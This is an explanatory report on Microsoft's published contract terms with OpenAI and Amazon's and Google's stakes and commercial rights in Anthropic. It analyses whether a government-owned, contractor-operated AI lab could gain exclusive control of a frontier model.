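# Cloud partners' rights to OpenAI and Anthropic models and the prospect of government-operated AI labs

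## What would exclusive public control of a frontier model require?

OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build large AI models, buy computing capacity from cloud partners, which are bigger companies that also invest in the developer, resell its models or hold a license to them. Microsoft holds a license to OpenAI's models. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, supply its computing capacity and resell its models.

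Suppose the US government hired OpenAI or Anthropic to run a government-owned laboratory. The company's contracts with its partners would still stand, and a partner might claim rights in a model that the company brought into the laboratory or trained there. The contracts would settle some of this, but the companies have published only parts of them. Exclusive control of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) would also require the power to stop others from running it, which a government could lack even if it ran the model on its own machines every day.

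### A lab that the government owns and a company runs

In a government-owned, contractor-operated lab, the government owns and funds the facility, and a private or nonprofit organization runs it under contract. The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project. According to *Historical perspective*, an archived history of these labs, the government asked the University of California to operate what is now Los Alamos National Laboratory. The government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university provided the employees and managers. Companies have also held such contracts. AT&T ran Sandia National Laboratories until Lockheed Martin took over in 1993.

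The federal government relied on outside contractors to build the atomic bomb because, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025), it had neither the necessary physics nor the manufacturing skill itself. Similarly, most of the people who know how to train frontier AI models work for the companies that sell them. The nuclear precedent is less applicable to exclusive control. The Senate report on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 presented management contracts as a way to reconcile a government monopoly on making fissionable material with free enterprise. Statute created that monopoly, and the contracts only determined who would do the work. A government AI lab would start without a monopoly, because private companies already own leading models and have promised other companies rights in them.

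The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchasing, provides a type of contract that closely fits such a lab, the management and operating contract. Under it, a contractor runs a government-owned or government-controlled research or production facility on the government's behalf, and the facility primarily serves a major program of the agency. The head of the agency must authorize the contract in writing, cannot delegate the decision, and needs statutory authority to make it. Only the Department of Energy has used these contracts. Its operators employ about 100,000 people, while the department itself employs about 14,000. Sixteen of its labs are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a status for organizations that do long-term research for a sponsoring agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development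 Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020) classifies these centers as a special type of government-owned, contractor-operated lab.

An AI company could come in by that route. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35* (2025) allows an industrial firm to run an FFRDC, either as an autonomous organization or as an identifiable separate unit of a parent. To set up a new center, the sponsoring agency must:

- confirm that existing sources cannot meet the need as effectively;
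- publish a notice at least 90 days ahead, unless a law requires the center;
- have enough expertise of its own to judge the work;
- notify the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy;
- get the approval of the agency's head.

If the Defense Department planned to fund the center from its own appropriations, it would also have to send Congress a report and wait 60 days. The Department of Energy generally requires the operator to be a subsidiary formed solely for that contract, with a performance guarantee from the parent. The subsidiary may take outside work only if the contract allows it. The operator would therefore probably be a new subsidiary of OpenAI or Anthropic, while the parent continued its commercial business. The FFRDC rule against competing for federal contracts applies to the center but not to its parent.

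A company with cloud partners might run into rules on conflicts of interest. An FFRDC must be free of such conflicts, and a contracting officer must make sure that the parties have dealt with them before awarding a management and operating contract. A parent company that owes a cloud partner access to its new models arguably has a conflict, though neither rule mentions this case. The Department of Energy's criteria for using management and operating contracts also still include work "wholly or at least substantially separate from the contractor's other business". A lab that trains the successor to a company's main commercial product would struggle to meet that criterion, but it may be dropped. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that the drafters of the recent rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation removed the criteria for identifying these contracts. The older version of the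 regulation's *Part 17* has a section for those criteria, and the rewritten version does not.

Whoever wins the first contract may keep it for a long time. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* states a preference for open competition, with extensions decided case by case. But when the office compiled that page's table of contracts, the department had never put Stanford University's 1962 contract for the SLAC accelerator laboratory out to bid. The rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation attributes such long tenures to the unusual nature of the work, which often leaves the government little ability to create competition or replace a contractor. It therefore requires contracts that give the government "broad and continuing rights" to involve itself in technical and managerial decisions.

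Under the Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation's *970.5245-1 Property* (2024), a standard clause for these contracts, the government normally takes title directly from the vendor to equipment that the operator buys at the government's direct expense. The operator may use the equipment only for the contract. The government would therefore normally own purchased chips, but if the operator rented capacity in a cloud partner's data center, the partner would presumably still own the hardware. Separate clauses on data and patents allocate rights in what the lab produces, so owning a chip does not mean owning the weights stored on it.

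### Weights, methods and know-how

"The model" can mean several things, and an owner can license each separately. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the code to run them can use the model. Training methods are the training code, the choice and order of the data, the settings, and the techniques that keep thousands of chips working on one job. Know-how is what the staff have learned from training models and have often never written down, such as which early signs of trouble in a training run are reason to stop it.

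A license to a model's weights alone lets the holder run and adapt the model, but helps much less with building the next one. A license to the methods doesn't include a finished model, but a holder with enough chips, data and skilled people could use them to train a comparable one. So even if a government controlled every copy of the weights, others with the methods and those resources could still train a similar model.

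Know-how is harder to keep because it is lost when people leave. Department of Energy labs partly address this by keeping the workforce at the site when the operator changes. No one knows whether AI researchers would stay when a parent company is ready to take them back.

### Five powers

Exclusive public control means that the government can hold and use a model and can also keep every other party from holding or using it. That takes five powers:

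- Holding: the government has a complete copy of the weights, with the code to run them, and can get at it without the operator's help.
- Using: the government may run the model for any purpose it chooses.
- Changing: the government may retrain the model, adapt it and build successors from it.
- Excluding: the government can stop the developer, its cloud partners and everyone else from having or using the model.
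- Acting alone: the government can do all of this without a third party's consent.

An agency could license a model from an AI company, keep the weights on its own servers, run the model for its analysts and retrain it on its own files, yet still lack exclusive control. The company could sell the same model to the public through a cloud partner, and the agency could not exclude anyone from using it. The license could also forbid the agency to give its copy to a new contractor without that partner's consent.

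Ordinary procurement rights don't give the government exclusive control either. Where it has "unlimited rights" in data, the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) lets it use, reproduce and adapt the data for any purpose and permit others to do the same, but gives it no power to forbid others from doing so. Obtaining a copy of the data requires a separate provision. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 27.4*, the data-rights clauses only establish who may do what with data, so the contract itself must specify what the operator has to deliver.

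Storing a model's weights on government hardware doesn't by itself give the government control of them, because the engineers who run the machines work for the operator, a separate contractor. In a passage of *United States v. New Mexico* (1982) that the Department of Energy reproduces, the Supreme Court described these contractors as having "substantial autonomy in their operations and procurement practices" under the government's general direction. If only the operator's staff can decrypt or run the weights, the government can't use them without the operator, even though they are stored in its building.

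How much of this a government needs depends on what it wants the lab for. It doesn't need to exclude anyone if it only wants a strong model for its own analysts. But to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation, or a military advantage to itself, it needs exclusive control, which it can't have if even one outside party holds a lasting right to the model.

### What a cloud partner might hold

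Cloud partners' claims differ a good deal in what they can block. The table gives the ordinary meaning of each, but a contract's wording can widen or narrow it.

| Claim | What the partner can stop | What the partner cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive license: permission to use the model that the owner promises to give to nobody else, within stated limits | The owner giving the government the same permission inside those limits | Uses that fall outside the limits |
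| Non-exclusive license: permission that leaves the owner free to license others | The owner cutting off the partner's own use while the license lasts | The owner licensing the government as well |
| Right to resell: permission to sell customers access to the model | Sales through a rival cloud, if the right is exclusive | Research and internal use that involve no sale |
| First refusal: the chance to take a deal before the company gives it to someone else | The company signing with another party before the partner has had its turn | The deal going ahead once the partner declines |
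| Stock: part ownership of the company | Decisions on which the shares carry a vote or a veto | Everyday licensing and research |
| Debt: money that the company owes the partner | Steps that the loan agreement forbids, such as selling major assets | Work that the loan agreement leaves alone, while the company keeps paying |
| Spending commitment: a promise to pay the partner a minimum sum whether or not the company uses the capacity | Escape from the bill if the company takes its computing elsewhere | The company working at a government site |

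An exclusive license is the most serious of these rights for the government's use of the model, since it can leave the government with no valid permission at all. A non-exclusive license is just as serious an obstacle to excluding others. The government may hold, run and retrain the model as it likes, but the partner may go on using it too. A right of first refusal mostly threatens the power to act alone, because the government and the company may agree on everything and still have to wait for the partner's answer.

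Owning stock in an AI company does not necessarily give a government or a cloud company control over its models. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, relays reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, and describes small, non-voting holdings as one form public ownership could take. A government with such a holding would share in the company's profits but have none of the five powers over its models.

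### Model A and Model B

A hypothetical case illustrates these distinctions. The government owns a site and the chips in it. Its contract with an operator, a subsidiary of an AI company that has a cloud partner, begins on 1 January 2028. The subsidiary brings in the company's current model, Model A, and by mid-2030 has used federal money to train a successor from it, Model B. The parent keeps a copy of Model A and continues to sell it throughout.

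Model A is background technology, meaning models, code and methods that existed before the government contract and that the operator brings to it. Model B is site-made technology, which the operator first produced under the contract. The government generally gets unlimited rights to data first produced in performing a contract, so its rights depend heavily on which category a technology falls into.

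The distinction between background and site-made work is clear enough for whole models but less clear for what goes into them. The operator might make Model B by training Model A's weights further, or by training a new network on Model A's answers. In either case, Model B derives partly from a model that the government did not pay for. Training code raises the same difficulty. Engineers who arrive with the parent's code in January 2028 will have rewritten much of it by mid-2030, and unless someone keeps careful records, nobody will be able to tell which lines of code are background and which are site-made.

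The cloud partner therefore has two ways to claim Model B. It can argue that Model B is a new model from a corporate family that owes it access to new models. It can also argue that its existing rights to Model A extend to Model B, because Model B descends from Model A. These arguments rest on different contract language, so one could succeed even if the other failed.

A change of operator would test the government's control of the model. If the lab were an FFRDC, the Federal Acquisition Regulation would limit its sponsoring agreement to five years before review and renewal, so the first term would end no later than 31 December 2032, about two and a half years after Model B was finished. The agreement must specify who owns the capital assets if the relationship ends. The chips would stay, and perhaps most of the staff would too. The new operator would still need permission to run and retrain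 Model B, and permission for whatever part of Model A remained inside it. If that permission had to come from the old operator's parent or the parent's cloud partner, the government could not act alone.

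## What rights does Microsoft hold in OpenAI's models?

Microsoft holds a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products that runs through 2032. OpenAI can therefore license the same models to the US government, but it can't give the government exclusive control of any model that Microsoft's license covers. The previous version of the agreement also gave Microsoft a right to OpenAI's confidential training methods, but it is less clear whether Microsoft still has that right.

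Nearly all of this comes from two short announcements on OpenAI's website, dated 28 October 2025 and 27 April 2026. Both summarize a contract in a few bullet points and leave out the definitions, exceptions and termination clauses that usually decide a dispute. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, lists bond agreements, stock plans and the chief executive's 2014 offer letter as exhibits, but no agreement with OpenAI. US securities rules generally require a company to file contracts that are material to it and fall outside its ordinary business, so Microsoft presumably thinks its contract with OpenAI doesn't meet that test. OpenAI depends on the agreement much more than Microsoft does, so if it offered shares to the public, its prospectus would probably have to describe the terms in more detail, and might attach the contract with the sensitive parts blacked out.

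### The terms before October 2025

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when it put $1 billion into the lab's for-profit arm. According to *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, an article in the Argentine newspaper Ámbito, the deal made Microsoft the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses and made Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the only cloud on which OpenAI could operate. Taken literally, the Azure term would have kept OpenAI from training a model on government-owned machines unless Microsoft agreed.

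In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further multiyear investment and again described Azure as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In a public description of its structure from that period, OpenAI said it excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from everything it licensed to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI's own board was to decide when the company had reached it. The board could therefore have ended Microsoft's claim to later models by declaring AGI. On those terms, an AGI system built by a government lab might have been free of Microsoft's license from the start.

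By January 2025, Microsoft's exclusive cloud arrangement with OpenAI had loosened. Microsoft said at the time that the contract would end in 2030, and it accepted a right of first refusal on new computing capacity. Ámbito attributes the strain between the companies to OpenAI's need for more computing capacity than Microsoft could provide. OpenAI had also joined Oracle and SoftBank in Stargate, a $500 billion data center project. Microsoft and OpenAI replaced their old terms in October 2025, after almost a year of difficult negotiations.

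### Models and products through 2032

With the October agreement, OpenAI's for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and would include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which it didn't specify. OpenAI could therefore no longer deny Microsoft access to its most advanced models by declaring that it had built AGI.

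A declaration of AGI would still have ended the exclusivity of Microsoft's rights and Azure's position as the sole cloud for OpenAI's API. (An application programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's machines.) Microsoft would have kept a nonexclusive license through 2032. OpenAI would have stopped owing Microsoft a share of new revenue, but would have paid what it already owed over a longer period.

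Because so much depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, the companies agreed that OpenAI would no longer decide this alone. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI did not say who would appoint the panel, what test it would apply, or how long it could take.

The license ends in 2032, but OpenAI has not said whether Microsoft must then delete the weights it holds or may keep running the models it already has. This might hardly matter commercially, since old models would have little commercial value. It would matter a great deal to a government that wanted to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation, because an old model can still be dangerous.

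### Research IP

The October terms treated OpenAI's methods separately from its finished models. OpenAI defined research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. Microsoft's rights to it would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The announcement sorted OpenAI's technology as follows:

- Research IP includes the confidential development methods and, as an example, models intended only for internal deployment or research.
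- Research IP excludes model architecture (the design of the network), model weights, inference code (which runs a finished model), fine-tuning code (which adapts one) and anything related to data center hardware and software. Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these.

The list of exclusions does not mention the code for the main training run, in which a model learns most of what it knows, or how the training data is chosen and prepared. Both look like confidential development methods, so they were probably research IP. If so, Microsoft had a right to the most valuable part of OpenAI's know-how, but for less time than it had a right to the models.

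OpenAI didn't say how Microsoft would exercise that right. Microsoft might have been entitled to training code and documents, to regular briefings from OpenAI's researchers, or only to use whatever it happened to learn. The difference matters because a team with working training code can reproduce a model far more easily than one with only permission and a general description of the method.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's internal models are less clear. Research IP includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research, yet it excludes model weights, and a model consists mostly of its weights. OpenAI introduced the exclusions with the words "Beyond that", which suggests that they apply to everything except internal and research models. If so, the whole of an internal model is research IP, including its weights, and Microsoft's right to it ends no later than the end of 2030.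 The other possible reading is that weights are never research IP. Microsoft's right to the weights of internal models would then last through 2032, and the mention of internal models would cover only how OpenAI designed and trained them. The first reading fits the wording better, because on the second the mention of internal models adds almost nothing to the definition. But a one-paragraph summary isn't enough to determine which reading the contract supports.

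Either way, the October terms gave Microsoft rights to an internal model from the beginning, so OpenAI could not keep a model from Microsoft just by never releasing it. Only the end date of those rights was unclear. If the license applied to the government site at all, Microsoft would have rights to Model B, the hypothetical model finished there in mid-2030, for either about six months or two and a half years.

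### Limits on what Microsoft could build

The October agreement freed Microsoft to pursue AGI, alone or with other companies. The announcement presented this freedom as new, which implies that the earlier contract had restricted Microsoft. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology in the attempt, but if it did so before anyone declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which are limits based on the amount of computation used in training.

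OpenAI did not publish figures for the compute thresholds, saying only that they were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of October 2025. The thresholds most likely capped the compute Microsoft could use to train models with OpenAI's technology, though "subject to compute thresholds" could also mean that larger models triggered some other duty. Either way, the thresholds would have had little effect at first and more as training runs grew.

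The thresholds also show that Microsoft's license went beyond hosting and resale, since there would be no reason to limit the models Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology if it had no right to build any. On its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to evaluate its products and lower its costs. Its examples were a multistep search process in its Copilot assistant and a research tool that adjusts its reasoning to the difficulty of the request. Both involve engineering on top of OpenAI's models that an ordinary reseller wouldn't need to do, but neither shows that Microsoft retrains OpenAI's weights.

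### National security customers and open weights

Under one October term, OpenAI could now provide API access to US government national security customers on any cloud. The word "now" suggests that it previously had to use Azure for them too. The term covers only national security customers, which might leave out a civilian science agency, and only API access, which lets a customer use the model without receiving the weights. An agency that bought this access would have the power to use a model but none of the other four powers that exclusive control requires.

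Another October term is more relevant to handing over weights. OpenAI announced that it could now release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, if they met certain capability criteria, which it didn't publish. The change implies that the earlier contract had limited OpenAI's freedom to give weights to others, and that some limit remained for models that failed the criteria. Transferring weights privately to a government differs from releasing them publicly, but while Microsoft's license was exclusive, OpenAI would have been unwise to send its best model's weights to a government site without checking the contract.

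Under the remaining October terms, OpenAI could develop some products with other companies, but any API products among them had to run exclusively on Azure. Microsoft's rights no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

### Amazon's distribution right and the threat to sue

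The October terms were first seriously tested in February 2026, when Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI made it the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, a platform on which companies build and manage AI agents. In March, the press reported that Microsoft was threatening to sue over the arrangement. *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, an article on the investment website Insider Monkey, cites a *Financial Times* report of 31 July that Amazon had completed the full investment for a stake of roughly 5 percent.

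Under the published terms, OpenAI could sell products other than its API on any cloud, but it had to keep the API itself on Azure. The two sides could have disagreed about which rule applied to an agent platform. OpenAI could have called it a product with its own features, and Microsoft could have answered that Amazon's customers were in effect buying API access to OpenAI's models.

On 27 April, before any court had ruled on the question, the companies amended their agreement. OpenAI won the right to serve all its products on any cloud, which removed the most likely ground for a lawsuit. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, and the payments it received from OpenAI no longer depended on whether anyone had reached AGI. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the threat of a lawsuit contributed to the deal.

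A threat reported in the press is weaker evidence of how a partner enforces its terms than a filed claim. It suggests that Microsoft was willing to fight, but it is little evidence of how strong its case was. Still, the dispute was over who could distribute one product, a much smaller matter than giving a customer an entire model. A government that planned to take OpenAI's most capable model off the commercial market should expect Microsoft to read its contract at least as closely.

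### What changed in April 2026

OpenAI (2026) described the April agreement as an amendment meant to simplify the partnership. The table sets its main terms beside those of October.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| License to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Research IP | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
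| Expert panel | Verifies OpenAI's declaration of AGI | Not mentioned |
| Compute thresholds | Apply if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before a declaration | Not mentioned |
| National security customers | API access on any cloud | Not mentioned, but OpenAI may serve all products on any cloud |
| Open-weight models | Release allowed if they meet capability criteria | Not mentioned |
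| Sales through Azure | API on Azure only, until AGI | Products ship first on Azure, then on any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap |

For a government lab, the most important change is that Microsoft's license is now non-exclusive. Under the October terms, a government that wanted its own license to an OpenAI model might have needed Microsoft's agreement until the panel verified AGI. Since April, OpenAI has been able to grant such a license itself, unless some unpublished term prevents it. The amendment does not help a government that wants to exclude Microsoft, because Microsoft keeps its own license.

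The requirement to ship first on Azure could cause problems for a model that OpenAI built for a single customer, if such a model counted as a product. OpenAI did not say how long a head start Azure gets, and a single day might be enough. Azure loses its priority if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, this requires both conditions, so Azure would keep its priority if Microsoft could support a product but chose not to. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) paraphrased the exception with "or", which would end Azure's priority much more easily. The companies may well have meant "or", but only the contract can show which word they used.

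### The missing terms

OpenAI did not mention research IP, the expert panel, the compute thresholds or the national security clause in the April announcement. The omission has two plausible explanations that lead to opposite conclusions.

The word "amended" is one reason to think Microsoft's research rights survived. An amendment normally changes the terms it names and leaves the rest of a contract in force, so a company announcing one would not need to list what stayed the same. The wording of the license also supports this. In October OpenAI separated Microsoft's rights to "models and products" from its rights to research, and in April it mentioned "models and products" again but not research. That is consistent with a negotiation that covered only models and products and did not change the research rights.

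The amendment's purpose supports the view that it removed the expert panel. The companies wanted simpler and more predictable terms, and AGI had been the main source of unpredictability. Under the October terms, a verified AGI declaration would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its rights to research IP and its share of OpenAI's revenue. The April terms ended the exclusivity and made the revenue payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress, so only the research IP rights could still depend on the panel. Negotiators trying to take AGI out of the contract might not have kept an expert panel for one clause.

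Neither argument is strong enough to rely on. If the research IP provision was dropped, Microsoft's right to the methods might have ended in April 2026, although its engineers would still know what they had already learned. Or the companies might have moved the methods into the general license, which would extend Microsoft's access to 2032, when it would otherwise have ended by 2030 at the latest. That would be worse for exclusive public control than the October terms.

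The loss of the national security clause would matter much less, because OpenAI can now serve all its products on any cloud, presumably including API access for national security agencies. Neither version deals with weights that a government stores and runs on its own machines, since a government data center isn't obviously a "cloud provider" and a copy of the weights isn't API access.

### Reports of a later revision

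On 28 July 2026 Malik, writing for the Pakistani news site ProPakistani, reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had revised their partnership again. His article cites no new document, and all the terms he lists also appear in OpenAI's April announcement: the non-exclusive license through 2032, OpenAI's freedom to use other clouds, the release of its products first on Azure, the end of Microsoft's payments to OpenAI and the cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. He was most likely describing the April amendment.

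*Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) raised a similar doubt in June. It reported that the companies had just rewritten their agreement in a way that freed Microsoft to compete directly with OpenAI, but Microsoft had been free to pursue AGI on its own since October 2025. In late October 2026, Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, still treated the April agreement as governing OpenAI's payments, so the April terms are probably still current.

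The current terms may change before 2032. The companies rewrote their agreement twice in six months, and Microsoft warns investors that arrangements may end early or need renegotiation if they fail to anticipate changing circumstances. That warning covers acquisitions and alliances in general, but it appears soon after a mention of the OpenAI partnership. A government that planned a lab around the published end dates would be relying on terms that Microsoft and OpenAI can change between themselves.

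### Microsoft's stake and its share of revenue

Microsoft also held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, a stake OpenAI valued at about $135 billion. That percentage is on an as-converted, diluted basis, meaning it counts securities that could turn into shares as though they already had. Microsoft had paid $11.7 billion of a total commitment of $13 billion by the end of 2025, according to a summary of one of its quarterly reports by Game Industry Library (2026).

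Microsoft's stake has since shrunk to 25 percent in June 2026 and 24 percent in September, according to Infobae, which adds that Microsoft did not explain the decline. New investors are an obvious cause, because issuing shares to them reduces the percentage of OpenAI that Microsoft owns. New shares equal to 5 percent of the company, about what Amazon reportedly received, would alone cut a 27 percent stake to less than 26 percent.

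A stake of this size gives Microsoft influence but probably not control. In its annual report, Microsoft accounts for OpenAI under the equity method, which American companies normally use when they have significant influence over a business but don't control it. OpenAI did not say in either announcement what votes or vetoes come with the shares, so Microsoft could have a say over certain major decisions. The license appears to be independent of the stake. OpenAI listed the two separately in April, and nothing in either announcement suggests that Microsoft would lose its license if it sold its shares or its percentage kept falling.

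Microsoft's income from OpenAI has grown while its stake has declined. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026. That was about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, and more than it earned from Xbox, search and advertising, or Windows PC licensing and Surface devices. Infobae reported that OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion over the previous fiscal year, about 7 percent of Microsoft's revenue.

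Microsoft has not separated cloud bills from revenue sharing in these figures. TechCrunch has reported that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, but neither company has confirmed the percentage. According to leaked documents described by Ámbito, the net payments were $865.8 million for the first nine months of 2025.

If the government paid OpenAI to run a lab, Microsoft might claim a share of the fee as OpenAI revenue, depending on how their agreement defines revenue and whether it counts a subsidiary's income. This would make the lab more expensive but would not give Microsoft any rights to the model. The claim would also end before Microsoft's license does, because the revenue payments stop at the end of 2030, or earlier if OpenAI reaches the cap.

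## What do Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic and its models?

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their stock carries almost no voting rights. They also run Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in their data centers and sell access to it. No public document gives either company a license like the one Microsoft holds to OpenAI's models, which helps a government that wants exclusive control. But the contracts under which Amazon and Google host and sell Claude are not public, and they could contain rights that would limit that control.

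The public knows more about Anthropic's partnerships than about OpenAI's because Anthropic has listed its shares on the stock market. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its registration statement with some of its contracts attached, and it amended the statement in November. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion and was complete by 19 November except for the exchange of shares for payment, which usually happens within a day or two of the first trade.

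### Stock without votes

Amazon and Google hold Class N stock in Anthropic. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes this stock as identical to the Class A stock it sold to the public except in voting and conversion. Each Class A share has one vote, while Class N shares have none unless the law requires it. A Class N share generally converts to a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated third party. Anthropic says the holders of Class N stock are primarily strategic business partners.

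Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware law lets even holders of non-voting stock vote on some charter changes that would harm their class of stock. It does not give them a vote on whether the company licenses a model or takes a government contract.

Anthropic's seven co-founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust control the most important votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the co-founders hold a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, while all Class A holders together have 49.9 percent. The trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. If the government bought Amazon's entire holding, the shares would gain votes because the government is an unaffiliated buyer, but the founders could still outvote it.

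Amazon would own 14.7 percent of Anthropic after its IPO and Google 13.7 percent, according to an amended filing reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Anthropic then sold more shares than planned, so the final percentages are probably slightly lower. The two stakes were worth more than $300 billion at the offer price, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

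### How a 14.7 percent stake fits under a 12 percent cap

Amazon made much of its investment through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may exchange for stock at a price set in advance. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives conversion prices of about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan. Each dollar lent at the lower conversion price converts into stock worth nearly $40 at the offer price. Before the offering, Amazon could have exchanged its outstanding notes for 1.84 billion shares, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026) values at about $152.8 billion at the offer price.

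Amazon didn't convert all of them because its agreement with Anthropic limits its ownership to 12 percent. Amazon can waive the limit but "has elected not to waive" it, according to the amended filing. Yet the same filing lists Amazon's ownership as 14.7 percent.

The two percentages almost certainly use different totals. The 14.7 percent is Amazon's share of the stock outstanding after the offering, while the cap probably uses a fully diluted total, which includes employees' stock options. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon owns 1.92 billion Class N shares. The Tech Portal values Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion on its outstanding shares and $1.5 trillion fully diluted. At $83 a share, those values imply roughly 13 billion and 18 billion shares. Amazon's holding is more than 14 percent of the first total but less than 11 percent of the second. If the second total leaves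 out Amazon's unconverted notes, Amazon's share rises to between 11 and 12 percent, which is about the most the cap would have allowed.

This is an inference from rounded figures, since nobody has published the formula in plain terms, but Amazon's behavior supports it. Amazon converted only enough notes to add about 280 million shares and kept the rest, convertible into another 1.56 billion shares, as debt. If it had converted every note, it would have owned 23.8 percent.

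Amazon can waive the cap itself, so the cap probably exists for Amazon's benefit, perhaps to keep its stake below a level with accounting or antitrust consequences. A government therefore couldn't rely on the cap to keep Amazon's stake small. But a larger stake wouldn't give Amazon control, because the notes convert into the same non-voting stock.

The remaining notes also make Amazon a creditor. If the notes limit the sale of major assets, that limit might stop Anthropic from transferring ownership of its main model to the government, but it would not stop the company from running a government lab.

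### Money that depends on chips and revenue

Reports disagree about how much Amazon has invested in Anthropic. NDTV Profit gives $13 billion, with an option to invest $20 billion more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which carries Bloomberg's figures, gives about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more. Both total $33 billion. The difference is probably a $5 billion installment from Amazon that GIC (2026), a Singaporean state investor, listed as part of Anthropic's May funding round. NDTV Profit seems to count it as still to come, and Hindustan Times as already paid.

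The table uses the second version, with Google's figures from the same article and ownership figures from the amended filing.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested before the offering | About $18 billion | About $23 billion |
| Promised beyond that | Up to $15 billion | Up to $20 billion, including any stock bought alongside the offering |
| Condition for more money | Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity | Anthropic meets performance targets |
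| Stake after the offering | 14.7 percent | 13.7 percent |
| Ownership cap, which the holder can waive | 12 percent | 14.99 percent |

Amazon would pay its remaining money in installments of $5 billion. According to Infobae, Google has already bought $10 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the public offering, which would leave about $10 billion of its commitment. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the companies' filings and finds that Amazon held every Anthropic note outstanding at the end of September, so Google appears to hold only stock now.

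These conditions let a partner withhold money but not block a project. If Anthropic moved many of its researchers to a government site, its commercial business might grow more slowly and miss one of Google's targets. Losing the money tied to that target would probably not stop the company from taking the contract. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it received the proceeds of the offering, although it has promised to spend far more than that on computing.

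### Board seats, vetoes and what regulators found

Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board and no observer at its meetings, according to NDTV Profit. Google holds Class N stock, which doesn't let it vote for directors. Either company could still have a veto, or a right to advance notice of certain deals, under a separate contract. Such terms would most likely be in Anthropic's investors' rights agreement or its financing agreements with Amazon and Google. Investors' rights agreements usually cover financial information and the registration of shares for sale, but some also require an investor's consent to major decisions.

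Competition authorities, which can demand confidential documents, have investigated these partnerships. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained varying degrees of consultation, control and exclusivity rights, and warned that the partnerships could give them sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. The commission did not publish the contracts or specify in its summary which cloud company held which right. The report is good evidence that some partners had more than an ordinary shareholder's rights, but weak evidence that Amazon or Google could block a government contract.

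In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Amazon's investment in Anthropic as a merger because Anthropic's UK business was too small to meet the legal thresholds. The decision therefore doesn't show how much influence Amazon has over Anthropic. In November, the authority found that Google's partnership with Anthropic had not given Google "material influence", the lowest level of control that UK merger law recognizes.

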